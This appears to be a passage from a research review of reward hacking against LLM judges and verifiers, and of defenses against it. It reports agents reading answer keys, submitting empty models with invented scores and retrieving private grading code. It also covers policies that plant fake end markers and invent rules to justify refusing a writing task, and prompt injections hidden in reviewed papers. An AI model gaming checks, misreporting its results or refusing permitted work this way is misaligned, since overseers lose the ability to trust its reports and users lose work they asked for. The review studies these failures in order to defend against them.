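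Policies can also discover planted verdicts without an attacker's help, as Kenton and colleagues' solver did with its fake comments from a judge or critic. A policy will more easily learn a prompt injection like this if it resembles the policy's usual writing.

### How an injection could travel through a pipeline

All these experiments tested evaluators that read the policy's answer directly. In a pipeline with a critic or a checker, the judge also reads what that component writes, and may trust it more than the answer. If an answer says "an expert has confirmed this result" and the critic quotes that sentence in its summary, a claim the judge is supposed to doubt now appears in text it is supposed to rely on.

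Automated peer review provides evidence for the first half of this path. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) describes a test in which a program converts papers to plain text before a language model reviews them. The program is designed only to copy text, so it extracts hidden instructions along with the visible text and passes both to the model.

An LLM reviewer is a kind of critic, and planted text can change what it writes. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in low-scoring papers led several models to give higher scores and make fewer negative remarks. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), planted text made GPT-5-mini list only one weakness in 30% of cases and give a perfect score in another 30%. The topics of the reviews hardly changed overall, so a later judge might have trouble noticing the manipulation.

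Some review systems pass findings from one stage to the next. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes one that the AAAI-26 conference used in a pilot. It examines a paper under several headings, keeps the findings, drafts a review, criticizes the draft and writes a final version. If hidden text in the paper made an early finding less critical, that change could carry through to the final review. The self-critique might catch it, but if that stage also reads the paper, the same text could mislead it. The system's developers withhold the exact prompts partly to make injection harder.

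The peer-review studies measured the reviewer's own text and scores. They didn't test whether a judge would accept a corrupted component's output, so that step is an inference. It is plausible, because most of the judges that Shah and colleagues tested relied on a faulty record instead of evidence they could read themselves. But that record was a database entry, and a judge may treat a critique differently.

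An error could reach the judge in at least three ways. The component may quote the planted text, as in the example. The text may mislead the component, which then reports only a wrong label, such as "supported", so the judge sees nothing suspicious. Or the component may invent the missing content, as General-Verifier did. A judge that read General-Verifier's explanation would find a correct answer there and might credit the policy with it.

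Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers when a planted sentence appears only in the answer, and 50% when the critic's report repeats it. If the critic repeats it 40% of the time, the overall acceptance rate for wrong answers is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26, more than double the rate without quotation. But a critic that quotes the sentence as an attempt to mislead the judge might push the rate below 10%. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver's fake comments disappeared once a real critic took part.

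Developers could test whether a critic's quotation of a sentence changes the judge's verdict by comparing three cases: the sentence appears only in the answer, the critic also quotes it neutrally, or the critic quotes it with a warning. If the judge accepts more answers when the critic quotes the sentence neutrally, the pipeline needs limits on what its components pass on.

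## Isolating evaluators from the policy

Developers can isolate evaluators from the policy in three ways. They can limit what components pass on, which mainly stops planted verdicts. They can make the judge work out its own answer before it uses the policy's, which stops convincing mistakes from misleading it. They can also keep tests, answer keys and scores where the policy can't read or change them, which stops leaks and tampering.

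### Training that makes mistakes more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of answers to grade-school math problems. For each of 128 questions, the model wrote four answers and judged them without a reference solution. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Each model went through two such rounds. The held-out audit was a comparison with the known answers.

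Zhou had the policy answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Over three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded matches with the known answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge did not become more lenient, so the acceptance rate was inflated by using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not by the training method.

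A short formula shows how far a judge can overstate a policy's accuracy. Let *a* be the accuracy and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − FNR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is

$$p = a\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

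$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of correct ones. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. Training raised the false positive rate to 0.906 in the run with the smallest increase of the three, and raised the average gap to 0.735.

Since the FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. A policy that is usually right leaves little room for this kind of reward hacking, as Zhou's other settings confirm:

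| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4 billion parameters, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The largest gaps come from a setup that deliberately held accuracy down, so they don't predict what would happen in ordinary training. But hard tasks also keep accuracy low. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned normally about programming problems solved 27% of them, and its own verdicts overstated this by 20 percentage points. When Zhou had the model pick what it judged the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

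### Answering before judging

Zhou first tried telling the judge to recompute the answer itself and reject the policy's answer if it was uncertain. After the policy was trained, this judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Combining judges from several model families did not solve the problem either.

Changing the judge's procedure lowered its false positive rate to 0.012, or about one of the 90 or so wrong answers in the sample. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and it accepted the policy's only if they matched. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. On the full test set, this judge accepted 1.0% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

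This works because of a simple limit. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the policy writes 15. A judge that works independently accepts 15 only if it also arrives at 15, in which case the judge is wrong too. Its FPR therefore can't be higher than its own error rate on the problems that the policy got wrong:

$$\text{FPR} \leq 1 - s$$

where *s* is the share of those problems that the judge solves. Zhou's judge solved about 93%, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. The measured rate was even lower because two models that both make a mistake often arrive at different wrong answers. The judge that was supposed to recompute had an FPR ten times the ceiling, so either it did not really recompute or the policy's answer influenced its result.

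The experiment doesn't prove that independence alone made the difference, because some of the improvement may come from having more tokens for reasoning. Zhou limited ordinary judgments to 256 tokens, in a format that listed the score before the explanation. In a replication with a different policy, the independent solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

The independent verdict also resisted hacking when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Under the ordinary judge, the false positive rate had risen from 0.65 to 0.89 on the same questions. Accuracy stayed about the same with both rewards, so preventing the hacking did not make the policy better at mathematics.

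In the replication, Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and ordinary judge. Acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and hardly changed in the other two, so a weak judge does not always lead to hacking. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems independently and supplied the reward, its false positive rate stayed near 0.005 in all three runs.

The final comparison between the two answers is essential, because a judge that writes its own solution but never compares it with the policy's answer could still accept an opener that contains no answer. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute this weakness to judges solving the question themselves. When answers are numbers or short strings, plain code can do the comparison, and an empty answer would match nothing.

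Answers to many tasks cannot be compared this way. Two correct programs may look completely different, so a judge that has written its own program still has to decide whether the policy's program is right. On the programming problems, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. For research reports, Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

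Even when answers are easy to compare, a judge that solves only 40% of the problems has a ceiling of 0.6. A policy rewarded for matching the judge could also learn its habitual mistakes.

In a composite pipeline, the judge may need similar protection from the verdicts of other components. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares a judge that sees earlier scores to a person whose estimate drifts toward the first number they saw, even an uninformative one. Shah and colleagues' judges behaved much like this when a faulty record made them miss outdated citations that most of the judges could spot from the texts alone. Developers could have the judge record its own verdict before it sees another component's, and require a reason for any later change. Zhou's experiments did not include such components, so only argument supports extending the protection to composite pipelines.

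### Passing labels instead of prose

Even when its answers are independent, an evaluator can still obey instructions hidden in the text it reads. One way to contain these instructions is to keep them from reaching the next component. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for agents in which one model reads untrusted text and another decides what to do. The first model can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list.

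In one example, a shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Converting the review to scores removes any instructions to the agent that it contains. The success rate of prompt injections fell to zero in three test cases, on shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs.

In a reward pipeline, a checker could send the judge only a claim number, a passage number and one of three labels: supported, contradicted or not found. Such a report would have no room to pass a planted sentence to the judge. But text that misleads the checker can still change the label from "not found" to "supported", and Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false or misleading content from the attacks their design covers.

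Restricting what messages may contain seems to matter more than using a structured format such as JSON, since a JSON field can still hold a persuasive sentence. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a test of 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. When agents exchanged messages as JSON, 14.18% of the attacks still worked. When the developers separated the agents and their access to tools, 0.31% worked, and with both measures none did.

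Fixed fields also remove useful information. Kenton and colleagues' critic helped the judge by explaining in a few sentences why an equation had only one real root. A field containing "error in step 4" would have left the judge to work out why the step was wrong.

### Fixed fields and format gates in training

The two agent studies did not train any models, but in *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested fixed fields as part of a reward. They trained a judge to grade answers against rubrics, and a copy of the judge produced the reward by checking the judge's reasoning. The training code updated the copy at every step, so both models had the same weights. In one version, the copy answered YES or NO for each criterion, as the judge did, and the reward was the share of YES answers. In the other, the copy gave a single score from 0 to 4. The table shows the changes during training,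 with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Checker's output | Reward | Judge's accuracy | Judge's share of YES verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO for each criterion | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.730 → 0.791 |
| One score from 0 to 4 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 | 0.707 → 0.695 |

Both versions used fixed fields, but the first one still led to reward hacking. The shared weights probably explain this, since an update that made the judge answer YES more often also made its copy do so. A pipeline with a frozen checker doesn't have this weakness. The 0–4 version also asked the copy to rate the judge's explanation, so the output format may not fully explain the difference. Even with the 0–4 score, the copy's scores became less accurate after about 130 steps, and the judge then got worse on several outside tests.

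Liu, Zhuang and colleagues also used a format gate, a program that checks an output before any model scores it. The judge's output had to contain exactly one verdict per criterion and none of the markers reserved for the checker's input. This stopped the judge from making its section appear to end early or inserting a ready-made score. A program can enforce these rules no matter how persuasive the text is. The table compares score formats, so it can't show how much the gate helped.

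*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li et al., 2026) compared training an agent with and without a gate on its rubric score. The agent did office tasks that required files such as spreadsheets and Word documents, and a language model graded the files against a rubric. The gate set the rubric score to 0 unless the required files existed and were valid. Without it, an agent could save plain text under a Word file name and still earn partial credit for the text.

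The training reward rose steadily with the gate, but without it the reward collapsed after step 40 and the agent's outputs became much more random. The comparison used one small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT. A falling reward is not the usual sign of reward hacking, so the result is better evidence that the gate stabilized training than that it removed a large amount of undeserved credit.

Unlike a bonus for good formatting, a gate gives no points for format alone. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that learned to collect format points while getting the problems wrong.

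Gates and filters also need a safe default for outputs that don't match the expected format. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the judges normally saw only the policy's boxed final answer. The planted exploits contained no box, so the judges saw them unchanged. Rejecting every answer without a box would have blocked these exploits, although the policy might then have learned to put a lone bracket inside a box.

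### Marking the policy's text as data

Another approach lets the judge read the policy's full answer but surrounds it with markers and tells the judge to treat everything between them as material to grade. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) did this because the policies' answers in early experiments had included attempts to manipulate the judge. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the judge's training examples and also evaluated the finished policy.

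The policy learned to get around the markers. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, saying that platform rules forbade writing. It added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal and an invented rule against writing essays. The researchers read 100 outputs and found this strategy throughout. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high scores. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

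The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

This is stronger evidence about reward pipelines than most tests of prompt injection, because a policy found the exploit during training without an attacker's help. Security research supports the same conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) both found that defenses that depend on a model's own behavior generally fail once attackers adapt to them.

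Marking answers as untrusted also can't help when they contain no instructions. Zhou's judge was instructed to treat any instructions in the answer as untrusted student content, but it still accepted about 90% of the wrong answers after training, because they contained mistakes and no instructions.

Developers can also withhold some of the policy's text from the evaluator. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote web agents' reasoning but left their actions and the results unchanged. The new reasoning raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%, and invented signs of progress misled judges more than changes in style did. Asking the judges to be careful or giving them more computation reduced the effect but did not remove it. For such tasks, a judge could read the record of the agent's actions without its reasoning.

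### Keeping the grading machinery out of reach

An agent that can run commands and open files may not need to persuade the judge, because it may be able to read the answer key or change a test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models used such shortcuts when an honest solution was available. The benchmark has four families of six-step tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a data set from fragments. The instructions did not mention monitoring.

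A grader outside the agent's workspace checked the results, and a set of fixed rules identified exploits from a log of the agent's commands and file use. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found that the rules had wrongly flagged 3 of 50 runs and missed no exploits in the other 50.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It noticed a folder of grading data, found the record numbers there and copied them in two calls. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a classifier. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up scores. In its written reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission under time pressure.

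Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, while GPT-4o used them in 0.9% of runs, o3 in 11.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Two of the models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, allow a closer comparison because they share a base model. From that base, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four task families. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

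Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit in four ways. The table shows the exploit rate across all models with each measure alone and with all four together.

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| File names or codes that change with every task | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step was really carried out | 4.4% |
| No access to grading data and other unneeded files | 4.1% |
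| Protected grading files and strict checks on output format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The success rate was 83.2% without protections and 82.8% with all four. This difference is well within the noise, so protecting the grader did not hinder honest work. If each measure had removed its share of exploits independently, about 1.3% would have remained. The actual rate was 0.8%, which suggests that the measures block largely different exploits.

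The unprotected rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average across individual models, perhaps because it includes longer chains of tasks. Exploits were more common in longer chains, especially from the fifth step on, when the grader starts using data the agent can't see. Harder versions of the tasks also raised the rates, even though the loopholes stayed the same. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models that had used no exploits reached 1.8% and 1.2%.

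Thaman tested finished models and did not train any in the protected environment. Even rare exploits can matter during training. At a rate of 0.8%, a training step with 256 attempts would contain about two exploits, which is close to the lowest exposure at which any pattern spread in Lyu and colleagues' runs. But Thaman's remaining exploits are probably of several kinds, and some may not earn a reward.

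In a composite pipeline, developers have more to protect than tests and answer keys. Tan and colleagues hide their rubrics and reference answers from the agent. The checker's explanations may also need hiding, since the attacker in the study by He and colleagues was more successful when it could read why a fact-checker had reached its verdict. Hiding explanations conflicts with designs in which a critic helps the policy revise its answer. The risk extends beyond benchmarks. OpenAI says that in July 2026 some of its own agents retrieved private grading code from its research computers.

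### When the criterion itself is wrong

Isolating the evaluator can't stop an honest-looking answer from meeting a bad criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy satisfied an incomplete rubric by writing long answers, without planting verdicts or tampering with the grader.

Each form of isolation would have left that reward almost unchanged. Fixed fields would have contained the same list of satisfied criteria, and restricting access to the rubric would not have changed what it rewarded. Even if the judge had written its own answer first and noticed that the policy's was bloated, it could not have lowered the score because the rubric had no criterion for brevity.

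## Adversarial training of evaluators

Adversarial training changes the evaluator itself rather than limiting what reaches it, as isolation does. Developers collect answers that received undeserved rewards, label them as wrong, retrain the evaluator on them, and then resume training the policy.

Retraining the evaluator lowers a pattern's false-positive rate and therefore its exposure, but it doesn't change how often the policy writes the pattern. The evaluator's other flaws remain, so developers have to choose between hardening the evaluator once before policy training and updating it throughout.

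### Hardening a judge once

After finding that judges accept openers such as "Thought process:", Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM, a judge meant to resist them. They started with 160,000 graded answers published by other researchers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labeled it wrong. A typical sentence stated what the solution would need to find. None of the added sentences matched the ten strings they used for testing. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples.

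The table compares Master-RM with the original model and with a judge trained on only the 160,000 graded answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average acceptance of the ten strings | Highest for one string on one dataset | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
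| Master-RM | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Training on the truncated answers barely changed ordinary accuracy. The difference between 0.91 and 0.90 was measured on 500 answers and could easily be noise. On a public test of verifiers, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, and on a harder version it rose from 82.5% to 84.4%. Most of the resistance seems to come from training on the ordinary graded answers, and adding the truncated ones removed most of the remaining vulnerability.

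Li and colleagues later tested both fine-tuned judges on strings that AdvJudge-Zero had found with other models. Master-RM accepted at least one of the strings on 9.6% of MATH questions, compared with 10.8% for the judge trained without truncated answers. On GSM8K the rates were 8.9% and 9.2%, respectively. Training on truncated answers had taught Master-RM to reject openers but gave it little protection against other strings. Neither judge was fooled when the strings followed a wrong answer instead of replacing it.

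### Choosing the examples

Li and colleagues also trained judges to resist their strings, using 10,000 examples per judge. Half of the examples were correct answers, and the rest were bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings inside plausible solutions. The team tested each judge on strings found with other model families and counted the judge as fooled on a question if any string worked.

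The rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4% for Qwen3-30B but rose slightly for Omni-Judge, from 30.4% to 32.3%. Chat headings made up a large part of Omni-Judge's training strings, while most of the strings that still fooled it on one dataset imitated the label of the reference answer. When the researchers sorted the same strings into nine kinds and gave each kind equal weight, Omni-Judge's rate fell to 10.0%.

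Training on more strings did not always help. Ten strings spread across the nine kinds lowered Omni-Judge's rate to 4.0%, but the ten most effective strings raised it to 98.2%. A set of 50 strings, 41 of them from two kinds, raised it to 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the extremes may not repeat. Still, developers who harden a judge should test it on kinds of exploits left out of its training.

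Hardening also worked in live training, at least on a small scale, with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters. None of the 20 runs on MATH and GSM8K with the hardened Qwen3-30B judge collapsed, compared with eight of the 20 with the original judge. On MATH, the average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 655 to 42. Across both datasets, accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74, even though the strings had not been chosen to block that exploit. However, in two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the policy's answers still became very short.

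### Training an attacker to find the flaws

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran the adversarial training loop several times before training the policy they wanted to improve. Their reward models give each answer a numerical score, and they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker to write bad answers that score highly.

The attacker needs a way to tell an overrated answer from a good one, so the researchers added a second reward model. The attacker's reward is

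$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *R*₁ is the target model's score, *R*₂ is the second model's score, and *T* is the average target score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The weight λ is usually above 1, and the constant *C* is large enough that missing the threshold always pays less.

Suppose *T* is 0 and λ is 2. An answer that scores 1.2 from the target and −1.5 from the second model earns 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.2. An answer that scores 1.2 from the target and 1.1 from the second model earns 1.2 − 2.2 = −1.0. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that only the target overrates.

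The researchers kept the attacks with unusually large disagreement and paired each one with a better-than-average ordinary answer, marking the ordinary answer as preferred. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

In a controlled setup, the attacker targeted an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true quality. For each of 128 test prompts, the attacker found an answer that the target rated above average and the larger model rated very poorly. A policy trained for too long against the target produced such answers for 1.3% of the prompts. The attacker also succeeded over 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of these models gave high scores to answers without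 punctuation or with random text in the middle.

An ordinary policy may never find many of these flaws. Still, policies could train against the hardened reward models for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This is better evidence of robustness than the failed attacks, which show only that one method of attack stopped working.

The labels came from disagreement between the two models, and Bukharin and colleagues checked when disagreement is reliable. Its correlation with true quality was almost zero for ordinary answers (−0.05) but −0.70 for the attacker's answers, on which the models disagreed much more. Disagreement can therefore identify extreme cases, but penalizing it on every answer would add noise. It also can't reveal a flaw that both models share, because both would score the bad answer highly.

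### Updating the evaluator during training

A policy's answers keep changing as it learns, even after developers have hardened the evaluator. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose during training. Updating the verifier together with the policy reduced the verifier's errors and gave better results on all five benchmarks.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows the effect in a small experiment without a language-model policy. A search program changed candidate programs to raise a verifier's score, over 250 steps on each of 40 tasks. Against a frozen verifier, the score stopped rising within about 15 steps, and the true score stayed at 0.178. Against a verifier that received corrections each round, the true score reached 0.297 and was still rising. With a fully reliable verifier it reached 0.869, so updating closed less than a fifth of the gap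 between the frozen and fully reliable verifiers. The updated verifier also became too strict, underrating the programs by about 0.10.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both the policy and the reward model at every training step on mathematics problems. Each update of the reward model compares a correct answer with a wrong one. A rule-based checker selects the correct answer from the policy's own attempts, because the answers it accepts are usually right. On a test of verifiers, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, although it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers. An assistant model produces the wrong answer by rewriting the correct solution to reach a false result, and the checker confirms that this result doesn't match the correct one.

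Hong and colleagues report a gain of only 0.54% in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Their wrong examples are full solutions with a wrong ending, not the policy's own exploits, so if the policy starts answering with a lone bracket, the reward model is never trained on a bracket labeled as wrong. Updating the reward model on high-scoring answers that fail an independent check would target such an exploit directly.

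### A critic that chooses what to check

Checking every claim in every answer takes a lot of resources. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) trains a critic to pick the claim or criterion most likely to fail, and an external validator checks only that. The critic earns 1 if the validator finds a failure and 0 otherwise, and the policy earns the reverse.

The design rests on a simple identity. If *R*<sub>c</sub> is 1 when an answer meets criterion *c* and 0 when it doesn't, then

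$$\prod_c R_c = \min_c R_c$$

If an answer meets the criterion it is most likely to fail, it meets all the others too. Checking that criterion alone would therefore be as informative as checking everything if a perfect critic chose it, but a weak critic can choose a different one and let errors through.

One experiment trained models to write short biographies, with FActScore's Wikipedia check as the validator. In one answer, the policy wrote that the scholar Amina Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic flagged the description of Wadud as a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim about the mosque and gave the location as a church hall.

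The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used less than a fifth as many calls as checking every claim. Each round covered 120 people, with ten biographies per person and four proposed claims per biography, for a total of 4,800 checks. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims, so checking every claim would take about 36,000 checks. RLAC's biographies contained slightly fewer correct claims, so its higher score comes from having fewer false ones. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 over three runs, compared with 0.793 for checking every claim.

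In RLAC's programming experiments, the critic proposes a test that the policy's program might fail. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for a method that used a fixed set of tests. RLAC averaged 56.6% on the benchmarks, and the other method averaged 55.9%. RLAC trained on 2,000 problems, about 9% of the other method's data.

Training the critic seems to matter, but a single score may not show it. With a frozen critic, Qwen3-4B reached a FActScore of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with a trained one, but it did so by making fewer claims. The number of correct claims fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the frozen critic and rose to 21.6 with the trained one. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. But the final difference on one benchmark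 was only 1.2 points, or about two of its 164 problems.

### The validator becomes the next target

In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the critic could win by persuading a frozen judge. RLAC's critic has to name something the validator can check, so confident prose doesn't help. But the validator's verdicts determine the rewards for both the policy and the critic, so both can gain reward by exploiting its errors.

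The policy gains reward by making false claims that the validator accepts, or claims too trivial to fail. Jiang and colleagues showed how much trivial claims can raise FActScore. The critic is rewarded when the validator wrongly rejects a true claim. If the validator marks claims as false when it finds no evidence for them, the critic can earn rewards by objecting to obscure facts, and the policy then learns to leave them out. The critic could also attribute a false claim to an answer that doesn't contain it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues block this by first checking that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cites.

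The validator for programming tasks has a similar weakness. It runs each proposed test on a reference program written by another model and compares the output with that of the policy's program. If the reference mishandles an unusual input, a critic that finds this input earns a reward whenever the policy's program handles it correctly. Reference programs from GPT-4o gave almost the same average result, 56.5%, which suggests that such errors did little harm here.

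The biography experiment can't show whether the policy exploited the validator, because FActScore supplied both the training reward and the final measure. A held-out audit with a different checker and other sources would be a better test. Still, the validator's quality clearly matters, since replacing its verdicts with random ones lowered FActScore to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619.

### Keeping the evaluator from outrunning the policy

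The clearest measurements of a jointly trained evaluator come from a different domain, live music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a melody without access to the upcoming notes. The main reward measured how well the chords fit the melody, and the model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody.

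The researchers added a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from sequences in existing music. If it gives a sequence a probability *D* of being real, the policy earns an extra reward of

$$R_{\text{real}} = -\log(1-D)$$

Repetitive chords are easy to recognize as artificial, so they earn little of this reward. But if the discriminator improves too fast, it recognizes everything the policy plays as artificial, and the reward no longer shows which changes would help. To prevent this, the training code updates the discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps. After that, it updates the discriminator only when the extra reward has averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates, which corresponds to a *D* of about 0.63. It made only 27 such updates in the remaining 800 steps.

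The discriminator raised chord diversity, measured as the effective number of distinct patterns, from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the original music's 27.9. The share of time the melody note belonged to the chord rose slightly, from 0.476 to 0.497. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results. Twelve musicians found that the new model adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system, but the two systems also differed in training data.

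The discriminator did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. Without the fixed rules that penalized faults such as invalid output and long repetition, the policy produced sequences that were not valid chords. Restoring only the rule against invalid output fixed this. Doubling the discriminator's weight made the chords fit the melody less well.

A discriminator rewards answers that resemble existing examples, so it can reward a false statement that resembles a true one. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) deals with this in language-model training by counting the discriminator's score only when an answer passes a separate verifier.

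### Forgetting and collapse

An evaluator trained only on the latest exploits can lose the ability to detect older ones, which the policy can then use again. *Right in the Right Way* calls this a common failure and mixes earlier answers into each update. Bukharin and colleagues' method avoids it by keeping all the old pairs and training a new reward model from scratch on old and new pairs together each round, which takes more computation.

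A changing evaluator also changes the reward for the same answer. The next version may penalize the answers a policy has just learned to produce for the previous one. In the worst case, the evaluator gives every answer the same verdict, and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

An evaluator can become too strict or too lenient during joint training. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a jointly trained verifier in a comparison method began rejecting nearly every solution, and final accuracy fell from around 45% to almost zero. CoVerRL avoided this by training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, though it also used a different training algorithm. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model wrote and graded the answers, and it drifted toward accepting everything. Its score on an instruction-following test fell about 19 points over 400 steps. As in *RecurSE*, where the judge and its checker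 shared weights, more lenient grading could raise the reward even if the answers did not improve.

Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator can also settle together into a new, less obvious form of reward hacking. Unlike collapse, which is easy to notice, this would leave the reward looking stable, and only a check outside the training loop would reveal the problem.

### Wrong labels for new exploits

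Adversarial training depends on a person or system recognizing that a high-scoring answer is bad. If the evaluator labels its own training data, it will label a successful exploit as correct, and training on that label will reinforce the mistake. *J-Zero* (2026), which retrains a judge alongside the policy, therefore requires labels that don't depend on the judge's output.

Training data for an evaluator can also mislabel good answers as exploits. An unusual answer that earns a high reward may be a good solution that nobody expected, and training the evaluator to reject it would discourage the policy from finding more. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a judge to prevent this. An attacking model reads a verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. The judge then decides whether the attacker found an exploit or solved the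 task honestly, and only exploits lead to repairs. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version. If the judge mistakes an exploit for an honest solution, that exploit does not get repaired.

Even Master-RM's simple labeling rule could produce wrong labels, especially for factual questions, because the first sentence of a reply sometimes contains the answer. This is rare in long mathematical solutions.

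### Critics that learn shortcuts

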